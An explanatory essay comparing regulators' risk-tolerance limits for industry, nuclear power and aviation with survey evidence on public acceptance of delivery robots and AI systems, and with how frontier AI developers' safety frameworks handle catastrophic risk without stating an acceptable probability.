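The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits. A company may continue to run a tolerable risk if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm they would prevent. HSE does not usually ask for further measures when a risk is broadly acceptable.

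The boundaries between the bands are yearly risks of death for one person:

| Boundary | Workers | Public, when others impose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who are paid and have at least some choice about the job. The gap is far smaller than the one Starr estimated, but Starr's voluntary risks included sports, for which this framework sets no limit.

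HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three bands to nuclear power. HSE published the first version of its nuclear document in 1988 on the recommendation of Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), Starr proposed the same upper limit on risk to the public, 1 in 10,000 a year.

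In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a relative safety goal under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million a year.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, below the level often considered broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at risk, an unfairness that an average can hide.

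### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE also has a limit for large industrial sites such as chemical plants. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people must not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from several industrial sites just tolerable after improvements.

The limit for accidents with many deaths can rule out a site that meets the limit for individuals. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and its worst accident would kill 50 of them at random. If the yearly chance of that accident is 1 in 5,000, each resident's yearly risk of being killed by it is 1 in 5,000 × 50/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the limit for an individual, but the plant has reached the limit for accidents with many deaths.

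The risk of a large accident also affects how much a company must spend on safety. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A company may therefore have to pay for a measure that would prevent many deaths in a single accident, even if it could refuse to pay for one that would prevent the same number of deaths occurring one by one.

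The numbers are less exact than they look. HSE describes them as guidelines to apply with common sense, and says the 50-death limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation has a much smaller number, but it measures something else. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, each failure that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability of the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. American regulators use the same figure.

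The guidance derives it from past accidents:

1. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About one in ten of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse than that in total.
4. An aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each one gets a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour.

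The guidance calls the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of failure, so it is not the accepted chance of a crash. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year in an aircraft that only just meets the total of one in 10 million per hour would face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 100,000 from system failures, which is in HSE's tolerable band. The two regulators' limits are therefore much closer than they look when stated as "one in 10,000" and "one in a billion".

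Manufacturers rely on engineering analysis and component tests because they can't confirm such a small probability by flying the aircraft. Even with no failures, they would need about three billion flight hours to be reasonably sure, which would take a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 200 years. Under the rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, which gives some protection against errors in the calculation.

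According to Khlaaf and Myers West, there are no agreed limits of this kind for AI systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no stable scientific consensus about the most capable systems.

### Two systems with the same expected deaths

An invented example shows why rare disasters need separate treatment. System A kills one person every year. System B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. Both have an expected death toll of one a year, which is the number killed multiplied by the probability.

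If each system serves a town of 10,000 people and System A's victims are random, the risk to each resident is also the same, 1 in 10,000 a year. Both systems are exactly at HSE's upper limit for imposed risks. But their records would look completely different:

| Years of operation | Deaths from System A | Chance that System B has killed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 99.5% |
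| 100 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.5% |

After ten years, residents would probably trust System B and want System A changed or closed. Their trust in B would have almost no basis. Suppose someone initially thinks B is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have the 1 in 10,000 risk. After ten years without an accident, the probability that B is dangerous should fall only from 50 percent to 49.98 percent, because a dangerous system would almost certainly have produced the same record.

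Limits on large accidents do not automatically treat B as worse. HSE's text gives only one point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, and the result depends on how one extends it to other numbers of deaths. One option is to require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites have used a steeper rule, in which it must be 100 times rarer. Applying both rules to HSE's point gives these results:

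| If ten times the deaths must be | Limit for 1 death | Limit for 10,000 deaths | System A exceeds its limit by | System B exceeds its limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | Once in 100 years | Once in 1 million years | 100 times | 100 times |
| 100 times rarer | Once in 2 years | Once in 200 million years | 2 times | 20,000 times |

Under the first rule, the two systems are equally bad because every expected death counts the same. Only the second rule gives extra weight to disasters. A regulator that says it is "stricter" about large accidents could mean either rule.

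### How much experience would be enough

Operators could in principle show that System B is safe by running it long enough without an accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95 percent confidence, they would need an accident-free run so long that a system with that risk would have at most a 5 percent chance of achieving it. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 30,000 years.

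Many copies can run at once, so 1,000 systems would need 30 years. That holds only if they fail independently and their design doesn't change. Copies that run the same software may all fail in the same situation, and if that situation has not yet arisen, a thousand failure-free records may be little better evidence than one. A major redesign also makes the earlier years of operation less relevant.

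The test would also be extremely dangerous if the system were unsafe. At a rate of one accident per 10,000 system-years, running the systems for 30,000 system-years would cause three accidents and 30,000 deaths on average.

Nuclear power shows how slowly such evidence builds up. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, which would not be enough for this test even with a perfect record. Five reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. Engineers learned a great deal from those accidents, but too late to prevent them.

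People can learn much faster from common problems with delivery robots. If one in 1,000 of Avride's trips at Ohio State University blocked someone's path, this would happen once or twice a day, and the company could find out within a week whether a software change had helped. Serious injuries are rarer and harder to count, but a company with a large fleet could still measure how often they happen within years.

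### What differs from buying a product

Acceptance surveys treat delivery robots as something to buy. This approach suits customers better than it suits pedestrians, and it would make little sense for people who live near a hazardous plant.

| | Ordering from a delivery robot | Meeting other people's robots | Living near a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the customer, who also gets the benefit | People who may get no benefit | Residents, few of whom may work there |
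| Whether they can stop | Yes, with the next order | Only by avoiding the street or persuading the council | Only by moving or persuading the regulator |
| Whether mistakes can be repaired | Usually, with a refund | Usually, but not after a serious injury | Not for the people killed |
| Whether experience teaches | Within a few orders | Within weeks for blocked paths, years for injuries | Hardly at all for the worst accident |

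A low survey rating from the plant's neighbours would have no effect, so their protection has to come from a law or a regulator. Price can't protect them either, because although a nervous customer can demand cheaper delivery in return for the risk, the neighbours aren't paying for anything and can't ask for a discount.

Whether mistakes can be repaired affects how much caution makes sense before a launch. A city can let a few robots onto the pavement, count the problems and withdraw the robots if necessary, as Chicago's pilot programme allows. This works only if the early mistakes are small. System B's first mistake would kill 10,000 people, and a pilot would almost certainly end before that mistake occurred.

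These differences do not always occur together. A mountaineer chooses a danger that can be fatal, while a pedestrian who has to walk around a parked robot faces a trivial problem they didn't choose, so an imposed risk isn't automatically worse than a chosen one. The case for setting strict limits in advance is strongest when people can't refuse the risk, the harm is permanent, and people get no warning from experience.

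### Whether equal expected harm deserves equal treatment

Many economists and engineers would object to treating Systems A and B differently. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) describe the usual technical view, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. On this view, society should be indifferent between a frequent small harm and a rare large one with the same expected value. Kasperson and colleagues add that most people do not see risk this way, but that doesn't prove the majority is right.

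The argument for equal treatment is that every death matters equally. Suppose a regulator can either halve the deaths from System A or cut the chance of System B's accident by a quarter, but not both. The first choice saves half a life a year on average and the second a quarter, so a regulator who chooses the second out of dread accepts one extra expected death every four years.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, add that people are bad at judging small probabilities. They find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times as large. Even scientists may fail to see how much more good it does to reduce the larger risk. Strokes kill about 1 in 2,000 people a year, five times the risk that System B poses to each resident. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses Zeckhauser and Viscusi's charge that officials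 overreact to nuclear power and chemical disasters and do too little about voluntary risks.

People may not want to give extra weight to disasters when asked directly. In the London transport study, Jones-Lee and Loomes found no significant premium for preventing deaths in large accidents over preventing the same number in small ones. The premium of about 50 percent for the Underground came from other features of the risk, such as passengers' lack of control.

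Fairness doesn't clearly favour System A either. Everyone in System B's town shares the same fate, while System A leaves a few families bereaved and the rest untouched. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for spreading risk equally can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophes.

One reply is that counting deaths leaves out part of the harm. If System A kills one resident a year, the town carries on, but if System B kills all 10,000, it also destroys the town's families, schools and businesses, and nobody is left to rebuild them. B's expected harm is therefore greater, even though the expected deaths are equal. Someone who believes in equal treatment for equal harm can accept this and add the missing losses to the calculation.

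Another reply concerns who bears the harm. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr noted that people may consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total is the same. Keating's *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003) defends the ordinary moral view that some risks call for more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. That view supports strict limits on imposed deaths and severe injuries, but it doesn't distinguish A from B, since both kill people who did not consent.

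Uncertainty about the probability is a stronger reason to treat System B as worse, even for someone who cares only about expected deaths. Ten years of records would reveal a large error in the estimate for System A, but not in the one for System B, which comes from a calculation that may have left something out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the engineers missed a flaw and that the true risk is 1 in 100 a year. Expected deaths are then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 a year instead of 1. Ten years without an accident would lower that figure only to about 10.

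## What the findings say about advanced AI systems

Researchers have also used acceptance models to study chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip for a user. The results look much like those for delivery robots. People want an AI assistant mainly because they expect it to be useful, and many use one without trusting it.

The most capable AI systems also pose risks to people who never use them, possibly including catastrophic ones. Acceptance surveys don't measure whether the public accepts those risks. Developers set their own limits, mostly without stating how much risk they consider acceptable.

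### Trust and usefulness in chatbot studies

*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) examined why students would use an AI learning assistant. Its results are remarkably close to those of the American delivery robot survey:

| | American delivery robot survey | Student chatbot survey |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to intention | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Trust to intention | 0.080 (not significant) | 0.077 (not significant) |
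| Variance in intention explained | 69.6% | 70.2% |

Such a close match must be partly luck, because the two models include different beliefs. In both models, trust may also affect intention through other beliefs, even though its direct coefficient is small. Students who trusted the assistant, for example, also tended to find it more useful, easier to use and more enjoyable.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI that helps people make decisions, also found that people who trusted the AI more saw less risk in it. People who knew more about the field the AI advised on saw more risk, perhaps because they could recognise its mistakes. If that is the reason, some people who consider an AI system safe may be unable to check its answers. Customers of delivery robots rarely have this problem, since they can easily tell whether an order has arrived.

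### Perceived risk and AI agents

*Toward agentic AI*, a study of AI agents by Hasselwander, Sunio and colleagues, is probably the closest counterpart to the delivery robot surveys. In July 2025 they surveyed 407 people in the Philippines who had already used generative AI. Respondents read about an assistant that was not yet available and would manage many everyday tasks by itself.

On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived risk averaged 3.55 and willingness to accept the assistant averaged 3.98. On average, respondents agreed that the assistant was risky but were still willing to accept it. The two ratings were only weakly related, with an estimated correlation of 0.172 after correcting for noisy answers and ignoring whether the relationship was positive or negative. For delivery robots, the correlation between perceived risk and intention was about −0.5 in both Germany and the United States.

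Perceived risk was much more closely related to objection, which the researchers measured separately. For this link, the same statistic was 0.517 and the path coefficient was 0.382. The model has no path from perceived risk to acceptance because the researchers expected risk only to increase objection.

Worry seems to have a similar effect on people who already use AI. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) found that anxiety about AI was associated with an intention to stop using it. Concerns about privacy, errors and not knowing how the AI works contributed to that anxiety.

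| Survey | Predictor | Outcome | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| German delivery robot survey | Perceived risk | Intention to use | −0.173 |
| American delivery robot survey | Perceived risk | Intention to use | −0.121 |
| Philippine AI agent survey | Perceived risk | Objection to use | 0.382 |
| Chinese teacher survey | AI anxiety | Intention to stop using | 0.46 |

The larger coefficients don't show that risk matters more for AI than for delivery robots, because the models include different variables. The Philippine model of objection includes only perceived risk, emotion and a few background variables, while the delivery robot models include usefulness, enjoyment and other beliefs that overlap with risk.

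The word "objection" is also rather strong. One of the three statements is that existing problems with generative AI make the respondent "take a wait-and-see approach", and someone who sees risks will tend to agree with that almost by definition. Another is about preferring human contact. Only the third, "I do not plan to use an AI super assistant", is an outright rejection, and its average was just 2.08. Perceived risk may therefore make people hesitate more than it makes them refuse.

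The risk questions also cover little of what an AI agent could do wrong. Three of the four are about giving it personal information, and the fourth is about whether its services are reliable. None covers harm to people other than the user, and the delivery robot surveys leave out bystanders in the same way.

People were choosier when asked what they would delegate. The 407 respondents could each pick up to three tasks, and 60 percent chose online research, but only 20 people (about 5 percent) chose making purchases. High general acceptance doesn't mean that people want an agent to spend their money, though those who left out purchases may just have preferred other tasks.

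### Minimum levels for accepting an AI agent

Hasselwander and colleagues also used necessary condition analysis and found that high acceptance requires some minimum of usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment and novelty. If the scores span the whole scale, an acceptance score of 4.2 out of 5 requires about 2.5 for usefulness and 2.0 for ease of use. In the Jiangsu survey of delivery robots, the corresponding minimums were 2.3 and 2.0, although that survey used a different cut-off for high intention.

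These minimums are all below the midpoint of 3, and average usefulness in the Philippine survey was about 4.1, so most respondents were well above them. As with delivery robots, a strong correlation could also produce these apparent minimums without any real threshold. The survey didn't measure trust, so it can't confirm or contradict the Jiangsu trust threshold of 2.192.

Perceived risk was the only necessary condition for objection. People needed a perceived risk score of about 3.3 to get 80 percent of the way up the objection scale, so those who saw little risk seldom objected strongly.

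The researchers report no minimum level of perceived risk that is necessary for acceptance. They did not test for a maximum, so the finding doesn't show that people will accept an AI agent however risky they think it is.

### Use has grown while concern has stayed high

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66 percent used AI regularly and 54 percent were wary of trusting it, so at least 20 percent used it regularly despite being wary. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society, which helps explain why someone might use a system they distrust.

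Trust in AI and use of it go together across countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent of people trusted AI and 80 percent used it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 percent in advanced economies. Distrust may therefore discourage some people from using AI, but it is far from a general barrier. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), so current use is probably higher.

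More recent figures come from the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half (49 percent) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In a separate series of polls, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Putting the two sets of results side by side shows how little concern has changed as use has grown:

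| Year | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% |

The wording of the ChatGPT question changed in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain most of the growth. Concern had risen earlier, from 37 percent in 2021. People in Tallinn became less afraid of delivery robots as they got used to them, but the surveys show no similar decline in concern about AI as a whole. However, each year's survey sampled different people, so users could have become calmer while other people became more worried.

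Survey results for young adults make it seem even less likely that experience with AI generally reassures people. Young adults use AI more than older people do, but 48 percent of those under 30 expect it to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. By June 2026, 55 percent of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of that age group had been, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

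Forty percent of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expect a negative effect on them personally. An acceptance survey that measures only perceived risk to the user would miss part of this worry.

### Why using AI is not consent to its risks

A student who knows that chatbots make mistakes and still asks one for help with an essay accepts the risk of a wrong answer. They can check the answer or stop using the chatbot. But if the same model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the student could not reduce that danger by closing their account. Their decision to use the chatbot is therefore little evidence of whether they accept it.

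Someone can believe that AI will do more harm than good and still have a reason to use it, because they would lose time every day by giving it up and would barely change the overall risk. Researchers would count this person as a satisfied user, even though the person might vote for strict limits on AI.

People don't always use AI by free choice. Half of the employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it. Some AI also appears without anyone asking for it. Sixty percent of Americans say they read the AI summaries in search results, perhaps only because the summaries are at the top of the page.

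About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Like pedestrians who never order from a delivery robot, they are exposed to risks from a technology they don't use. Pedestrians can avoid the robots by taking another street, but avoiding chatbots would not protect people from a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

Widespread use is still good evidence that people find AI valuable, and any fair judgement of its risks has to include those benefits. Gillespie and colleagues also found that 72 percent of people accept the use of AI, which is closer to existence acceptance than to an intention to use it. But 70 percent think regulation is necessary and only 43 percent consider current laws adequate, so many people's acceptance may depend on limits they don't think exist yet.

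### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

The share of people who name AI as an extinction risk depends heavily on whether the question mentions it. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), 1,452 British adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 percent of the public would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier British poll that included a list of causes, about 17 percent picked AI.

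Concern looks much higher when people consider AI by itself. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American citizens, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and 10 percent thought this impossible. But AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction. Most people apparently don't think of AI first, but many find the danger believable when asked about it.

Fewer surveys collect probability estimates. Elsey and Moss cite an American survey in which the median estimated chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Among 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 percent, and the average was 16.2 percent. The public's estimates deserve less weight than the researchers' because few people have practice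 judging such probabilities, but the researchers also disagreed widely.

Estimates of existential risk from AI can change within an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The attendees chose to come to the talk, and their high initial estimates show that they were unlike the general public.

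### What risk people would accept

None of these surveys asked what chance of a catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits, and no survey of the general public seems to have done so. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a related question, which is what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. Its answer comes from economic assumptions about how to value growth and survival, so it doesn't show what people would agree to.

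The public's estimates of extinction risk can be compared with the limits regulators set for other imposed risks. A 15 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over 75 years, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 460 for each person. That is more than 20 times HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Even a 1 percent chance, the most common answer, is about 1 in 7,500 a year, still above the limit.

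A person can think an AI catastrophe improbable and still give an estimate that would be too high for a chemical plant. People who answer "1 percent" may only mean "very unlikely", so their answer doesn't establish that they consider the risk unacceptable.

The measures people support are clearer than the risk they would accept:

- Across the 47 countries, 76 percent expect international laws on AI, 71 percent want government and industry to regulate it together and 69 percent expect regulation by national governments.
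- In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly.

People could agree with such statements without accepting a trade-off, because the questions did not ask them to give up cheaper services or medical advances in return. Sixty-seven percent of Americans also have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

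### Whether low concern means acceptance

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction do little to motivate people. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

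In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only compares messages with each other. If all 18 would persuade someone to sign a petition, that person must still mark some as least compelling. Existential risk could therefore come last even among people who are very worried about it. Its low score may also reflect the three particular messages used, just as one badly received message lowered the score for mental health.

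Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The test didn't measure any of these, so they remain possible explanations. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or that a petition couldn't help prevent it. The researchers also note that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, though they rank AI low compared with problems such as war and unemployment.

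People can also support strict rules for AI without worrying much about it. In an American poll from April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Yet 70 percent thought AI should have a regulator like the one for food and drugs, so at least 42 percent must have held both views. Similarly, most airline passengers probably don't worry about engine failure, partly because they assume that other people are working to prevent it.

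People's silence about catastrophic risk from advanced AI is weak evidence of either acceptance or opposition. To find out which view people hold, researchers could describe a benefit and a probability of disaster, vary both at random, and ask whether developers should go ahead. Studies of driverless cars have used a similar design for accident rates.

### How developers set limits

Since 2024, AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies revise their frameworks often, so some details will have changed since the review.

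Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which work roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses a kind of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. It describes an ability that would make the harm more likely, such as giving a novice substantial help in making the weapon.
3. It tests whether a new model has that ability.
4. If so, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft.
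5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, some frameworks call for a pause in development or release.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. Suppose two companies have models with the same knowledge of biology, but one is available to 100 vetted scientists and the other to a billion people. Both cross the same capability threshold, though somebody is much more likely to misuse the second. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often leave out such circumstances, including who might want to cause harm.

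No framework in the review stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no acceptable probability. A company that accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people could use the same definition as one that accepted only a 1 in a million chance, even though their expected deaths would differ by a factor of 10,000.

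Some developers also judge risk by comparison with other companies. Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. That is reasonable for a single decision, since holding back a model achieves less when an equally dangerous one is already available. But increases that each developer could truthfully call small can add up. If each of ten new models raised the existing risk by 10 percent, the total would be about 2.6 times as high.

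### Why developers don't state a number

The reasons given in the frameworks are mostly about measurement. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so it attached no acceptable level of risk to them. Cohere left out some dangers because it considered studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

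Estimating the risk is difficult because there are few past accidents to learn from, models change quickly, and many safeguards have no long record of use. A precise number could also mislead, because a company could choose assumptions that keep its estimate just below the limit.

However, a developer can set a risk tolerance before it can estimate the risk. It could declare that it would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, while admitting that it can't yet tell whether a model meets that standard. Aircraft manufacturers can't confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate by flying either, although they have much better evidence about the parts.

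Stating a tolerance would let outsiders object that the number is too high and notice if the company later raised it, though it wouldn't make a model safer by itself. This scrutiny may be another reason for leaving the tolerance out, since few companies would want to publish the number of deaths they are prepared to risk.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers can set these limits only because society has never agreed on a risk tolerance for AI. They draw on Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. They argue that companies that both measure the risk and decide whether to accept it have taken over a public decision in which they have a financial interest.

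The review by Stelling and colleagues supports part of this criticism. The twelve developers scored almost nothing for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. The law may reinforce the companies' choices, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company with a vague framework may therefore be less likely to be fined than one that makes precise promises.

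Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military and safety-critical uses of AI. They consider talk of "existential" risk speculative and think it helps companies avoid established safety standards. Many people who fear extinction would reject that claim but agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. The two groups disagree about which harms matter most, but a public limit on deaths could in principle cover both.

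A democratic decision wouldn't solve the measurement problem, and it would have to come from a government that most Americans don't trust to regulate AI. But elected ministers and regulators have set limits for chemical plants and nuclear power without waiting for perfect estimates. The stronger objection is that public priorities may not match the largest risks. Concern about jobs and children could produce laws that do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

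### Whether distrust will block useful systems

The evidence mostly suggests that distrust does not keep people from using AI assistants privately, although some people infer from acceptance research that unjustified distrust will keep the public from using AI systems that would do them a lot of good. American chatbot use rose by half in about two years while concern hardly changed, and trust has little direct effect on people's intention to use a technology when the statistical model includes usefulness.

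Distrust could still affect whether people use AI agents for particular tasks. People who perceive more risk tend to be more hesitant about AI agents, and few Filipinos chose to let an agent shop for them. If an agent could manage such tasks safely, cautious people would miss out on some convenience, but they could change their minds after trying it.

The inference is more convincing for systems that need public permission. A chatbot company can grow even if half the country dislikes AI, but delivery robots have to use pavements and data centres need land. A few determined opponents may be enough to stop them, as the refusal to expand in Chicago's 1st Ward shows. Even then, people may have good reasons to object that have nothing to do with misjudging the danger, such as losing their job or having to walk around a robot.

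### Whether easy adoption will hide large risks

One could also draw the opposite inference, that people will adopt AI so readily that nobody deals with its worst dangers. Acceptance research gives some support for how this could happen. Usefulness is the best predictor of use, and people can judge it within days. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two-thirds of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. A system also becomes harder to withdraw as companies and schools come to depend on it, so the pressure to keep it running grows even if evidence of danger appears.

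Adoption has not made people complacent about AI in general, since about half of Americans are still more concerned than excited about it. Heavy use also exposes faults. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice once in 10,000 conversations will do so 100 times in a million, and a developer that looks for those errors can correct many of them.

As with the invented System B, however, years of use without a catastrophe do little to show that the risk of one is small. Adoption figures can't show that the risk is large either. Estimating it requires evidence about what the model can do, who could misuse it and how well the safeguards work, and an acceptance survey measures none of these.
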